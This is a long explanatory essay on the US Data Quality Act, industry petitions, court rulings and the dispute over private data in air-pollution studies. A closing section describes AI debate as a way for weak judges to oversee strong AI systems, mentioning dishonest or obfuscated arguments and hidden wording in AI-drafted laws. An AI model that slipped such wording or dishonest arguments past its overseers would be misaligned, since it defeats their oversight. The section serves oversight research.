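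In November 2002, less than two months after the correction procedure opened, Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness and two growers' groups, the Kansas Corn Growers Association and the Triazine Network, filed a joint petition. They argued that the EPA had no validated test for hormone disruption, meaning a test that several laboratories had run by a common procedure and shown to be reliable. Without one, they said, the agency could not state that atrazine disrupted hormones.

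The EPA treated the petition as a comment on its draft. In October 2003 it approved continued use of atrazine, with a new sentence in its assessment stating that hormone disruption was not a legitimate ground for regulation at that time because the government had not settled on a test. Rick Weiss of the *Washington Post* reported in *"Data Quality" Law Is Nemesis of Regulation* (2004) that close observers gave the sentence significant credit for the outcome, although he warned that no single reason explained it. The European Union decided to phase out atrazine in the same month as the EPA's approval.

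The EPA was partly responsible for the missing test. In 1996 Congress told the agency to screen chemicals for hormone effects with validated tests and to begin within three years, but the EPA did not order the first tests until 2009. A rule that ignored evidence of hormone effects until a validated test existed protected every chemical in the meantime, however strong the evidence became, and gave manufacturers no reason to want the test finished.

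The petitioners also had a reasonable point. A single laboratory had produced the most striking results, others had trouble repeating them, and an expert panel that advised the EPA in June 2003 considered the evidence good enough to suggest a hypothesis but too weak to confirm or refute it. Four years later, after studies paid for by the manufacturer, Syngenta, had found no such effect, the agency concluded that atrazine does not harm the sexual development of frogs, which Hayes disputes. But the panel's answer would still let regulators weigh the uncertain effect according to its probability, while the petitioners' answer would exclude it as a ground for regulation.

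### The climate report

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes much federal regulation, used the Data Quality Act to challenge climate science. In May 2002 the government published a *Climate Action Report*, which drew on an earlier National Assessment of how a warmer climate would affect the United States. In February 2003 the institute petitioned the EPA to stop distributing the report. It sent a similar request about the assessment to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which replied that it had not disseminated the assessment.

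That August the institute filed the first lawsuit under the Act, against the White House science office. It argued that the assessment relied on computer models that nobody had peer-reviewed and that made wrong predictions. No judge considered the argument, because the two sides agreed in November to dismiss the case. The science office offered to add a disclaimer saying the assessment had not gone through review under the office's data quality standards.

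The disclaimer was true, but it gave no information about the models. The assessment dated from 2000, and OMB required review only of information that agencies first published from October 2002 onwards, so the same disclaimer would have been true of every older government document. A reader who did not know the dates could easily have taken it as an admission that the science had failed a test. The petition delayed no regulation, since none depended on the assessment, but it got the government to cast doubt on its own report.

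### The salt industry's suit

The third petition reached an appeals court. The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health, had funded the DASH-Sodium trial, in which about 400 volunteers ate meals with three levels of sodium. Blood pressure fell as sodium fell, and the institute advised Americans to eat less salt. In 2003 the Salt Institute, a producers' association, and the US Chamber of Commerce challenged the advice. They wanted the heart institute to release the blood pressure results for separate groups of volunteers, because they suspected that many healthy people would gain nothing from eating less salt. In ABA Journal's *Science Experiment*, they add that too little salt might harm some people.

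The request was sensible, because advice to a whole population should be good for most of it, and an average can hide groups that do not benefit. But subgroup results can easily mislead. Suppose a trial finds an average fall of 3 points, with a confidence interval of 1.7 to 4.3, and salt affects everybody equally. A subgroup with an eighth of the volunteers would have an interval about √8, or 2.8, times as wide. Even if its result were also exactly 3 points, the interval would run from about −0.7 to 6.7 and include zero. A critic could then report no significant effect in most of the subgroups, although salt affects them all.

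The institute turned down the petition and the appeal, and the two groups sued.

### Why the courts would not review denials

In a June 2004 ruling on the management of the Missouri River, a federal court in Minnesota had already concluded that Congress could not have intended private parties to sue under the Data Quality Act. Courts do not review decisions that Congress has left to an agency's discretion, and one sign of such discretion is a statute so vague that a judge has "no law to apply". The court found no meaningful standard in the Act because Congress had not defined quality, objectivity, utility or integrity, and had left no record of what it meant by them.

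Four days later the Justice Department asked a court in Virginia to dismiss the salt case, and in November the court dismissed it on several grounds.

- The plaintiffs lacked standing, the requirement that someone who sues must have suffered a concrete injury.
- The Act gave nobody a right to sue, because Congress had meant challenges to stay inside the agencies.
- The general law on agency decisions did not help either, because the institute's advice was not a "final agency action". It bound no one, which is also why the tobacco companies had lost their suit against the EPA.
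- OMB's guidelines let agencies make only the corrections they thought appropriate, so a judge had nothing firm to measure a refusal against.

In March 2006 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, which had ended the tobacco suit, upheld the dismissal. It held that the Act "creates no legal rights in any third parties", either to information or to its correctness, so a company that gets no correction has not lost any right under the Act.

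The vague drafting thus worked against the law's promoters. A detailed bill would have given judges something to enforce, but it might not have passed Congress unnoticed. OMB's flexible wording protected agencies from lawsuits as well as from rigid rules. Some critics of the ruling told Copeland that agencies would now take petitions less seriously. Others hoped for a better test case, since the salt producers had asked for the release of data, not a correction. The length of the tobacco companies' lawsuit suggests how much delay the Act could have caused if the courts had allowed lawsuits under it.

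### Who petitions, and what they get

The raw totals are misleading. In the year to September 2003, agencies reported more than 24,600 requests, but all except about 180 were for corrections to flood insurance maps. Many others were trivial, such as one telling the National Archives that it had misidentified people in a photograph of Richard Nixon with Elvis Presley. Researchers have therefore tried to isolate the substantive requests, but they disagree about which those are.

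The *Washington Post* found that regulated industries, business groups and their lobbyists had filed 32 of the 39 petitions with potentially broad economic effects. Shapiro (2005), a law professor and critic of the Act, testified that regulated businesses and their trade associations accounted for 72% of requests. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2006) classified 80 substantive requests from the first two years and found a lower share, 55%. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2006) welcomed the same figures as proof that over 40% came from outside industry.

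| Who filed (October 2002 to September 2004) | Substantive requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses, trade groups and other profit-oriented organisations | 44 | 55% |
| Nonprofit and advocacy organisations | 22 | 27.5% |
| Private citizens | 10 | 12.5% |
| Government bodies | 4 | 5% |

The table shows that industry filed most of the requests, and more of the weighty ones, but other groups used the law too. The second row counts nonprofits, which include think tanks like the Competitive Enterprise Institute, so it does not measure use by environmental or consumer groups alone.

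Most petitions failed. OMB counted 85 requests over the same two years. By the end of that period, agencies had refused 45, corrected something in 10, dealt with 13 by other means, and not yet answered 17. Petitioners appealed 28 of the refusals. GAO followed its 80 requests into 2006 and found 39 appeals, 8 of which led to a change. Results varied a good deal by agency. The Department of Health and Human Services changed something in 8 of 19 cases, and the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce in none of 10.

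OMB explained that agencies had turned down most serious requests because a reasonable scientist could have interpreted the evidence as the agency did, so possibly neither side was wrong. It suggested that petitioners would do better to complain that an agency had understated its uncertainty.

Later counts look similar. GAO's *Information Quality Act* (2015) found 87 correction requests from October 2009 to September 2014, of which agencies declined 59. Trade associations and advocacy groups filed 50, private citizens 16 and businesses 13. GAO counted trade associations and advocacy groups together, so the figures don't show industry's share. According to Sharfstein, the Department of Health and Human Services has received only 81 complaints in 25 years.

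### How much delay the petitions caused

Most agencies had promised to reply within 60 to 90 days, but eight of the first year's requests took more than five months, and GAO found that some took over two years to resolve. *Docket of Data Quality Petitions*, compiled by OMB Watch, a group critical of the law, gives the dates for the Arizona rancher's petition against Forest Service criteria for judging how grazing affects an endangered bird.

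| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Petition | 21 March 2003 | |
| First response | 20 June 2003 | 91 |
| Second response | 22 August 2003 | 63 |
| Appeal | 6 October 2003 | 45 |
| Response to the appeal | 20 April 2004 | 197 |

The matter took 13 months, and the Forest Service refused the petition, saying it had sent the document mainly to its own staff and so had never disseminated it.

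A slow response to a petition does not necessarily delay a rule. OMB's guidelines do not require an agency to stop using information while it considers a petition, so the rancher's cattle were subject to the same criteria throughout. OMB also told agencies to treat objections to a proposed rule as ordinary comments, which they have to answer anyway. Federal agencies issue thousands of rules a year, but only 16 of the 80 requests that GAO studied related to rulemaking, and agencies had handled 10 of those as comments.

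OMB reported that, to its knowledge, the Act had not affected the pace of rulemaking, but it was relying on impressions and had not collected data. GAO concluded that nobody could determine the effect, because neither OMB nor the agencies recorded what petitions cost. Agency officials told GAO that the work was not overly burdensome, though some offices had clearly taken on more of it without more staff. OMB Watch's *GAO Fails to Adequately Assess the Data Quality Act* understandably criticised the auditors for not going further, but there were no cost records for them to audit.

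A petition could be worth filing even if the delay it caused were too short to measure. If a rule costs an industry $100 million a year, a $50,000 petition pays for itself by delaying the rule for five hours, which no auditor could detect. Wagner told the ABA Journal that filing carries no penalty, whether the challenge has merit or not. Yet if companies had found that petitions reliably delayed rules by even a few days, they would presumably have filed thousands. They filed about 40 a year across the whole government, which OMB officials attribute to the fact that agencies make the final decision.

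Some of the Act's effects would not show up in any count. GAO noted that a petition filed before a rulemaking begins could influence when, or whether, an agency starts one. Borkowski thinks officials may hesitate to publish findings that they expect someone to challenge. Supporters of the Act have criticized Borkowski's employer, a university project on science and public policy, for receiving money from a fund connected with lawsuits over breast implants. The suggestion is plausible regardless of that funding, but it remains a guess. Industry could also delay government action without the Act. In the 1980s, aspirin makers spent years arguing that the evidence linking aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a dangerous childhood illness, was incomplete, and children died before warning labels appeared in 1986.

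Petitions took up officials' time, occasionally changed what agencies published and, in the case of atrazine, probably helped to remove a line of evidence from a decision, but nobody has identified a rule that they delayed. The record supports a narrower criticism than the one made in 2002, when critics predicted a flood of petitions and stalled regulations.

### The case for the law

William Kovacs of the US Chamber of Commerce told the ABA Journal that the Act helps make the studies behind government policy unbiased and testable. Steven Milloy, who ran the website JunkScience.com, called it a way to check up on people who use junk science to regulate others. Milloy is a poor witness because he had earlier run Philip Morris's coalition, TASSC, but the argument for the Act does not depend on him. Agencies make mistakes, and officials do not always want to hear about their own. A formal procedure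 with a written answer and an appeal to a different office is a reasonable remedy.

The Data Quality Act has produced real corrections. A chemical company pointed out that a contaminant had spoiled the sample in a government toxicology study, and after an appeal the National Toxicology Program took the study's abstract off its website. The Maritime Administration withdrew an outdated study of barge traffic. The National Legal and Policy Center objected to the National Institute on Aging's claim that smokeless tobacco was no safer than cigarettes, and the institute removed the claim in 2004. Tobacco companies no doubt welcomed the change, but it was correct, because smokeless tobacco, though harmful, is considerably less deadly than smoking.

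At a lawyer's request, the EPA added a note to its 1986 guide on protecting car mechanics from asbestos, saying that an update was under way. Shapiro warned that corporate defendants could use petitions to discredit documents they had failed to keep out of a trial. A safety guide like this one is the kind of document a sick mechanic's lawyer would show a jury.

Tozzi's centre has always insisted that the law is open to everyone. The Center for Regulatory Effectiveness (2004) quoted OMB's finding that "virtually all segments of society" had used it. Environmental groups, for example, petitioned the Forest Service for an analysis behind its new planning rule, and the agency provided it. OMB staff told Copeland that some public interest groups had deliberately not used the law, presumably because they opposed it and did not want to give it legitimacy.

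The best-known petition from that side came in 2018. In January the Justice and Homeland Security Departments had published a report, required by a presidential order on travel from several mostly Muslim countries, stating that 402 of the 549 people convicted of international terrorism charges since September 2001 were born abroad. The figure is weak evidence about immigrants because it leaves out domestic terrorism and includes people the government had brought to the United States to stand trial. Protect Democracy and the Brennan Center for Justice, two civil liberties organisations, asked for a correction and then sued. The Justice Department acknowledged that readers might criticise parts of the report but refused to change it, and in July 2019 it told the court that the Act provided no basis for a lawsuit. The report was still online, unaltered, that December.

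The defenders are right that the law is neutral in form, but the refusal shows the limits of that neutrality. The civil liberties groups had a better case than the salt producers and met the same obstacle. Agencies judge their own mistakes and are least likely to admit those that suit the government in power.

### The law in 2025 and 2026

The government is the most prominent recent user of the Act. In late 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed a web page that had stated that vaccines do not cause autism. The new version cites the Act as a justification and says that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism. According to Sharfstein, the health secretary said he had "personally instructed" the change, which was made without the expert consultation or peer review that the department's data quality rules require. An executive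 order on science that the president signed in May 2025 also sets stricter requirements for the studies that agencies use.

The page's wording resembles the industry's old demand for proof, except that here officials want proof of safety. No study can provide that proof in the form they ask for. A very large study might show that any increase in risk is smaller than 2%, but no study can show that it is exactly zero, so further studies will not rule out the possibility of some increase.

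Sharfstein, who worked for a leading Democratic congressman in the Act's early years and opposes the current health policy, now urges scientific and public health organisations to file petitions. OMB asks agencies to answer publicly within 60 days, which could draw attention to weak evidence even if the agency refuses to make a correction. A refusal might also help indirectly in court, because it is easier to accuse an agency of acting arbitrarily and capriciously if it has ignored its own quality rules. Tozzi had long predicted that advocacy groups would eventually embrace his law. By April 2026, no complaint about the autism page had appeared on the department's website. Anyone who files one will have the burden of proof, and the CDC will decide whether they have met it.

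## The fight over air-pollution studies with private data

In its 2002 guidelines for the Data Quality Act, OMB cited the re-analysis of two air-pollution studies as a way to check results without breaking promises of confidentiality. The re-analysis did not satisfy many of the studies' critics, who later tried to stop federal agencies from relying on any study whose data the public cannot see.

### The Six Cities study

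Vehicles, power stations and factories emit fine particles, less than 2.5 micrometres across, which can travel deep into the lungs. Early studies compared whole cities and found more deaths where the air was dirtier, but critics objected that the researchers had not accounted for smoking and other personal risks. Dockery, Pope and colleagues (1993), in *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities*, answered that objection by following individuals.

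Starting in the mid-1970s, the Harvard team enrolled 8,111 adults in six cities in the north-east and midwest. They recorded each person's smoking, education, weight and other risk factors, measured the air in each city and tracked deaths for 14 to 16 years. They then used Cox regression, which compares the people who die at each point in a study with similar people still alive.

The unadjusted death rate in Steubenville, Ohio, was 31% higher than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted city, according to Monforton (2012) on a public health blog. Adjusting for smoking, education, weight and other personal risks reduced the difference to 26% (relative risk 1.26, 95% interval 1.08 to 1.47). These factors explained only about a sixth of the gap.

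Philip Morris's 2.0 threshold would have ruled this result out, although it means 260 extra deaths for every 1,000 that would otherwise occur.

Young and Kindzierski, two long-standing critics, object in their polemic *The Air Quality Scam* that the sample size is really six, because the comparison is between cities, not individuals. They are partly right. The personal records allowed the researchers to adjust for smoking, but pollution varied only between cities, so any other unmeasured trait that set Steubenville apart would look like an effect of its air. The remedy is to study more cities, and in 1995 Pope and others published results for 552,138 adults whom the American Cancer Society had followed from 1982 to 1989. Across the 50 cities with measurements of fine particles, the death rate was 17% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted.

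The Harvard team also kept following its original participants as the air improved. *Reduction in Fine Particulate Air Pollution and Mortality* (Laden, Schwartz and colleagues, 2006) reported that death rates fell more in cities where fine particles had fallen more. That pattern is harder to explain by a fixed difference between the cities, such as local diet.

### Private records and the limits of 1997

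Earlier critics had asked for studies that adjusted for smoking and other habits. To do this, the researchers had to ask people about their habits, and the study's records were private because they promised to keep the answers confidential. They also gave confidentiality assurances to the National Death Index, the federal database researchers use to learn which participants have died.

As with the Fontham data, removing names would not have been enough to protect participants' privacy. A Cox regression requires data on when each person died, and in a town with 100 deaths a year, a date of death, an age and a sex will usually fit only one person. Publishing only the year of death and a broad age group would protect people better, but outsiders could no longer repeat the original calculation exactly.

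In 1997 the EPA set its first limits on fine particles, including an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). It relied partly on the Harvard and Cancer Society studies, which supplied some of the only data on how many deaths long-term exposure causes. Industry representatives, members of Congress and some scientists urged the agency to obtain the studies' underlying data so that others could check it. They suspected that the studies had not fully allowed for smoking or lack of exercise, and noted that the researchers had measured pollution for only a few years. Some also said that all data from federally funded research should be public.

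The tobacco companies saw an opportunity in the dispute. In 1996 a lawyer for R. J. Reynolds had proposed making the EPA meet explicit procedural requirements before it could issue scientific reports, so that the industry could avoid arguing about the science itself. According to *Trump and "junk science"* (2021), an article by the National Committee Against Smoking, a French campaign group, Philip Morris described the fine-particle issue as "remarkably similar" to secondhand smoke. The company listed possible supporters and opponents of new standards for science in food, drugs, chemicals, transport, energy, insurance and waste disposal. An internal review found that companies with similar concerns had responded in a "generally positive" way. Citizens for a Sound Economy, which the campaign group calls a front for the oil company Koch Industries, accused the EPA of hiding the Harvard data.

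The Harvard study was no use to a cigarette company, because it found smoking to be the risk factor most strongly associated with death. Philip Morris wanted the other industries' support for a general rule. The company's papers show what it hoped to gain from the alliance, but the oil and car companies had their own expensive pollution limits to fight and did not need a tobacco company to persuade them.

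### The re-analysis of 2000

Harvard looked for a way to let others check the data without releasing it. In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at its School of Public Health, offered the records to the Health Effects Institute, a research body that typically gets half its money from the EPA and half from makers of vehicles and engines. The Cancer Society later did the same. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) describes how the project worked.

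The institute appointed a panel of nine scientists to oversee it, excluding anyone who had worked on either study. A separate board drawn from industry, government, universities and other organisations commented on the plan. Thirteen teams applied to do the work. The panel checked them for conflicts of interest, including research meant to advance a position on the limits, close ties to the original researchers, and authorship of the EPA's review of the science. It chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

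In March 1998 everyone involved signed an agreement on access to the data. Krewski's team could use all the original data, but only in a secure computing facility, and could not pass it to anyone without the original researchers' written consent. They had to return or dispose of their copies at the end. Reviewers could see the data if they signed confidentiality agreements too. The team had to describe its methods and results publicly. The original researchers answered questions and could publish comments on the findings, but took no part in the analysis.

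Krewski's team first audited a sample of the records and found a few errors, such as people wrongly left out, but correcting these made no material difference. They then repeated the original calculations.

| | Six Cities | Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults followed | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities compared for fine particles | 6 | 50 |
| Difference between most and least polluted city (µg/m³) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
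| Original relative risk | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Relative risk in the re-analysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Re-analysis, per 10 µg/m³ | 1.14 | 1.07 |

The last row is each relative risk raised to the power of 10 divided by the difference in pollution, as in 1.28^(10/18.6) = 1.14. The smaller study found about twice as large an effect for the same amount of pollution, a difference not visible in the headline figures. Both studies point in the same direction, but a regulator would estimate very different numbers of deaths from them.

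The team next tested whether the results would disappear under different analyses. They added factors that the researchers had recorded but not used, including exercise, lung function and marital status, and the estimates hardly changed. When they allowed for the decline in pollution during the Six Cities study, the effect dropped substantially but remained statistically significant. They also found that the effect tended to be larger among people who had not finished high school.

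Two other findings weakened the original estimates. Neighbouring cities resemble one another in ways that affect health, so treating them as independent counts some of the same information twice. Every correction the team tried for this in the Cancer Society data reduced the estimate somewhat. Sulphur dioxide, a gas from burning coal, was also associated with death, and including it in the analysis reduced the estimated effect of fine particles. Krewski's team concluded that more than one component of city air might be responsible. The institute's reviewers agreed, though they warned that the correction for neighbouring cities might have removed part of a real effect. They also wrote that no single epidemiological study could establish that air pollution causes deaths.

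The critics were right to ask for the checks, which revealed uncertainties that the original papers had not. But none of the checks removed the association, and the suspicion that it came from faulty data or undisclosed choices of method turned out to be wrong. The checks also did not delay the 1997 limits. The institute timed them to inform the EPA's next review, which was due to lead to new standards in 2002.

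### From independent checking to public data

Congress passed the Shelby Amendment in October 1998, seven months after Krewski's team got access to the records and before the team had finished its re-analysis. On 1 August 2013, thirteen years after the re-analysis, the House science committee voted to subpoena the EPA for the data from both studies. The House's document archive holds the Health Effects Institute's report among the papers of that date.

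The standard rose over time. In 1997 the main request was for independent experts to examine the data, but later proposals would have penalised a study even if independent experts had already examined it. Not all critics changed their demand after the first was met, since some had wanted the data published from the beginning.

| Proposal | Treatment of a study whose data are not public | Outcome |
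|---|---|---|
| Secret Science Reform Act, 2014 and 2015 | The EPA could not rely on it | The House passed both versions, but the Senate never voted |
| HONEST Act, 2017 | The same, but the EPA would remove personal details from the public version and show them to anyone who signed a confidentiality agreement | The House passed it, but the Senate never voted |
| EPA proposal, April 2018 | Barred as a main basis for major rules, unless the EPA's head allowed it | The EPA revised it |
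| EPA final rule, January 2021 | Given less weight | A court struck it down within a month |
| Executive order, May 2025 | No automatic penalty | In force |

The EPA drew on some 50,000 studies a year. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected that under the first of these the agency would cut that number by about half and still spend about $250 million a year collecting data and making it available. The HONEST Act protected privacy better, but much less than the Health Effects Institute had. The institute chose one team after checking for conflicts of interest, while the bill would have let anyone who signed a form see the records.

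Andrew Wheeler, a former coal lobbyist who ran the EPA, announced the final version of the agency's rule on 5 January 2021. It directed the EPA, when weighing studies of how harm increases with exposure, to give more consideration to those whose data outsiders could use to check the results. Wheeler said this would reduce misunderstandings of the agency's decisions. Public health organisations replied that it would in effect block the use of studies of people, because these contain confidential health records and animal tests do not.

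The EPA set aside a study that linked the pesticide chlorpyrifos to slower brain development in children because it could not get the raw data from Columbia University. The National Committee Against Smoking said the rule had excluded the study, but the EPA had set it aside some months before the rule. Officials evidently did not need a formal rule to discount a study on these grounds.

Environmental groups sued in federal district court in Montana, where Judge Brian Morris heard the case. The EPA had put the rule into effect at once, which an agency can do if a rule concerns only internal procedure. On 27 January Morris held that a rule on how the agency must weigh evidence was substantive, so the EPA should have waited at least 30 days. His decision also undermined the rule's legal basis, because the EPA had relied on a power to manage its own internal business. The new administration asked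 him to strike the rule down, and he did so on 1 February. He did not decide whether giving less weight to private data is good science.

### The executive order of May 2025

President Trump returned to the issue with an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. Hardly any scientist would object to its definition of such science as reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, sceptical of its own assumptions, falsifiable, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest.

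The order tells agencies to publish the data behind influential findings, but only data they possess, and only where the law and their policies on personal information allow it. Harvard holds the Six Cities records, so the order doesn't require anyone to publish them. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* compares the order to the 2021 rule. The two share a purpose, but the order doesn't revive the rule, and its text is considerably milder.

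The order's indirect effects may matter more. Officials must assess a study's quality by its design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and "transparency and reliability of data", with no instruction on how to weigh them. An official could rate the Six Cities study highly because of the re-analysis or mark it down because the records are private. The order also directs officials to avoid "overly precautionary assumptions" unless the law requires them or they are otherwise relevant to the decision. Each agency designates a senior political appointee to oversee alleged violations, using the Data Quality Act's correction procedure. Agencies must also review the previous administration's actions between January 2021 and January 2025.

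### How agencies have applied it

The EPA must report every year on its progress. Its second report, *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), lists eleven activities between August 2025 and January 2026, including renewing the charters of three scientific advisory committees, naming new peer review coordinators and publishing a plan to assess fluoride. None involves rejecting a study because its data are private. The EPA has also proposed to write the order's definition of "weight of scientific evidence" into its regulations on chemicals, where it would outlast the order. The agency was still working out how to measure whether any of this improved its science.

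The order has more visibly affected how the EPA estimates risk. Since 1985 the agency's Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS) had estimated how toxic individual chemicals are, and other offices used its figures in their rules. In April 2026 David Fotouhi, the EPA's deputy head, cited the order when he reassigned that work to the regulatory offices. In his memo, *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi 2026), he also told the offices to review every past action that had used IRIS figures and encouraged outside bodies to do the same. The National Association of Manufacturers writes in *In NAM-Supported Move, EPA Closes Chemical Risk Assessment Office* that it had complained to the EPA about IRIS a year earlier. The EPA told ProPublica that the memo would not let anyone ignore regulations and that changes to permits or standards would still need public participation.

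Fotouhi mainly complained that IRIS staff made a cautious assumption at every step, and that the assumptions multiplied. If each of four steps includes a tenfold margin of safety, the final figure is 10,000 times stricter than the data alone suggest. His example was ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals need for sterilised equipment. Critics say the IRIS figure for it was at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the human body. The complaint about multiplying margins is fair, and Fotouhi openly called these choices "science policy judgments", as Wagner had urged agencies to do. The comparison with the body's natural level is weaker, because IRIS estimated the risk from additional exposure, and a substance can cause some cancers at natural levels and more when people breathe extra.

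In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 µg/m³, and industry groups and Republican-led states sued. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Revokes Defense of Stricter Fine Particle Pollution Rule* (2025) reports that in November 2025 the agency stopped defending the limit and asked the court to cancel it, arguing that it had not completed the review the law required. Earthjustice's *Court Upholds Life-Saving National Soot Air Quality Standard*, written by opponents of the EPA in the case, points out that the agency never disputed the science. In June 2026 the court upheld the limit, according to ELR's *Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026).

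The challengers have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. *Amicus Brief*, by Shapiro and Burrus, supports them, arguing that the EPA looked at only a few selected studies and that wildfire smoke and dust keep many places from meeting the limit. Selective review would be a fault, like the omission of studies from the 1992 assessment of secondhand smoke. But whether places can meet the limit has no bearing on whether people are safer at 9 µg/m³ than at 12.

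In January 2026 the EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. The change came with a rule on gas turbines. An earlier draft of that rule had estimated benefits of up to $670 million. The EPA wrote that its usual method gave the public "a false sense of precision", according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. A spokesperson told Good Morning America that the agency still considered effects on health and relied on "gold standard science". An opinion article, Mother Jones' *Trump's EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries* (2026), lists later decisions on vehicles, power stations and wood products that followed the same approach.

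The uncertainty is real. One source the EPA named is how the death rate changes with the concentration of particles, which Krewski's team said needed more work. But uncertainty is a reason to publish a range. Suppose a rule would cost $50 million and its benefits lie between $100 million and $600 million. The rule is worth having anywhere in that range, but an analysis with no figure for benefits shows only the cost. The executive order itself tells officials to document uncertainty and how it carries through their calculations, which is more useful than leaving the estimate out.

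Jay Bhattacharya, the CDC's acting director, delayed a report that COVID-19 vaccines had reduced hospital admissions by 55%, and reportedly wanted to wait for a randomised trial. The researchers had compared the vaccination status of hospital patients, a method long used for flu vaccines. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence but would take too long for a vaccine that changes every season. Daniel Jernigan, who resigned from a senior post at the CDC in 2025, complained that officials now accept weaker evidence of harm from vaccines than of benefit. The Los Angeles Times published his complaint in *Trump administration promised 'gold standard science.' Scientists say they got fool's gold* (2026), along with a White House spokesman's reply that the administration was keeping political agendas out of policy and that scientists who had stayed silent during the pandemic were "delusional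 or partisan hacks".

### The case for and against requiring public data

Supporters of stricter rules are right that many published findings don't hold up. In 2012 scientists at the drug company Amgen reported that they had tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with 6. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology experiments. Almost all the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only about a third of the repeats did. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, the think tank that had petitioned against the climate report, welcomes the order for this reason in *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis*. So does the National Association of Scholars in *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*. The association is a campaigning group, not the National Academy of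 Sciences, which has the same initials.

Access to data has exposed important errors. In 2010 two Harvard economists, Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that average growth was slightly negative in countries whose debts exceeded 90% of national income, and politicians cited the paper in support of spending cuts. Three years later a graduate student obtained their spreadsheet and found that a formula had left out five countries. After he and his colleagues corrected this error and revised other choices, average growth in the high-debt countries was 2.2%.

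But in the Amgen and psychology failures, scientists ran new experiments and got different results, and reading the original data might not have warned them. Public data helps mainly with checking a study's calculations, which is different from repeating the study. The evidence on fine particles is strong on both counts, since Krewski's team repeated the calculations and the much larger Cancer Society study found the same association in other people.

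Critics say that requiring public data excludes sound evidence and does so unevenly. Andrew Rosenberg of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued in 2021 that the availability of data does not show whether a study is sound. Bero told the French campaigners that transparency works only if it is applied fairly, and that demanding it for some kinds of study lets industries manipulate the evidence behind policy. Long-term studies of people would be the most affected, and they are also the most relevant to human health.

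Mother Jones' *The Problem With Trump Promoting "Gold Standard Science"* (2026) also objects to the label. In medicine, "gold standard" usually means the best method for one kind of question, such as a randomised trial of a drug. The article concedes that the order does not prescribe a single method, but warns that agencies may use the label as if the order did. The delay to the vaccine study suggests that this worry is reasonable, although one decision by one official does not establish a general practice.

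### What a private check can settle

The Health Effects Institute's project answered the main argument for public data, which is that nobody should have to take the researchers' word for a result that expensive rules depend on. An outside team went through the records, tried many other analyses and published everything except the personal details. If the Harvard researchers had made an error like the one in the economists' spreadsheet, Krewski's team would probably have found it.

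It could not show whether participants had told the truth about their smoking, or whether the dirtier cities differed in some way nobody had measured, and publishing the records would not have shown either of these things.

A private check depends on trust in whoever runs it, and readers who distrusted the institute could not examine the data themselves. The panel also avoided applicants with a stake in the outcome, who might have searched hardest for a mistake. More than one team, including one that industry chose, could have worked under the same agreement, with the same secure computers and the same duty to publish its methods. The project took more than three years and needed willing data owners and money from both sides. No agency could do this for 50,000 studies a year, but it could do it for the few on which a costly rule depends, while the rule goes ahead.

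The bills in Congress did not take such a check into account. The EPA could have relied on a study whose data nobody had examined, as long as the data were on a public website, but not on the Six Cities study. A better rule would require that qualified people independent of the authors have been able to examine the data. The Six Cities study would meet that requirement, and a manufacturer that wanted the EPA to rely on its own safety tests would have to open its records to outsiders too.

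## How AI debate rules treat arguments that nobody can check

The Harvard air-pollution study was large, but still small enough for an independent team to audit its records. Researchers who train AI systems expect some arguments that no person could audit, and AI debate is one proposal for judging them. Its designers have to decide which side loses when neither can show whether an argument is sound.

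### How a weak judge can supervise strong debaters

Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. That works for a short email but not for a long draft law, where a few words may give somebody power that nobody intended. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who held no elected office but wrote New York State laws that gave him enormous power without the legislators who passed them noticing. Expert lawyers might catch such wording by reading every line, but paying them to check every draft an AI writes in training would cost far too much.

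In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AIs through debate. One AI answers a question and defends its answer, while a second looks for mistakes in it. A judge who knows much less than either AI then picks the winner. The judge can be a person or a weaker AI trained to imitate one. Each debater gains whatever reward the other loses, and both practise until they argue well. If honest arguments win more often than dishonest ones, the training makes the debaters more honest.

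The critic can narrow the dispute so that the judge does not have to understand the whole subject. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that submits a large change to a computer program. The critic claims that one function gives a wrong result on one input. The first AI defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the critic objects to a single step, which uses a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the documentation does not match the installed version. The judge now only has to look up which version the program uses.

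The same narrowing works for any calculation that the debaters can divide into steps. Suppose an answer depends on 1,048,576 steps. The debater defending it states the result at the midpoint, the critic says which half contains a mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 halvings one step remains, and the judge checks it. If the answer is wrong, a critic who always picks a half containing a mistake ends at a false step. If the answer is right, there is no false step, so the critic loses whichever halves it picks.

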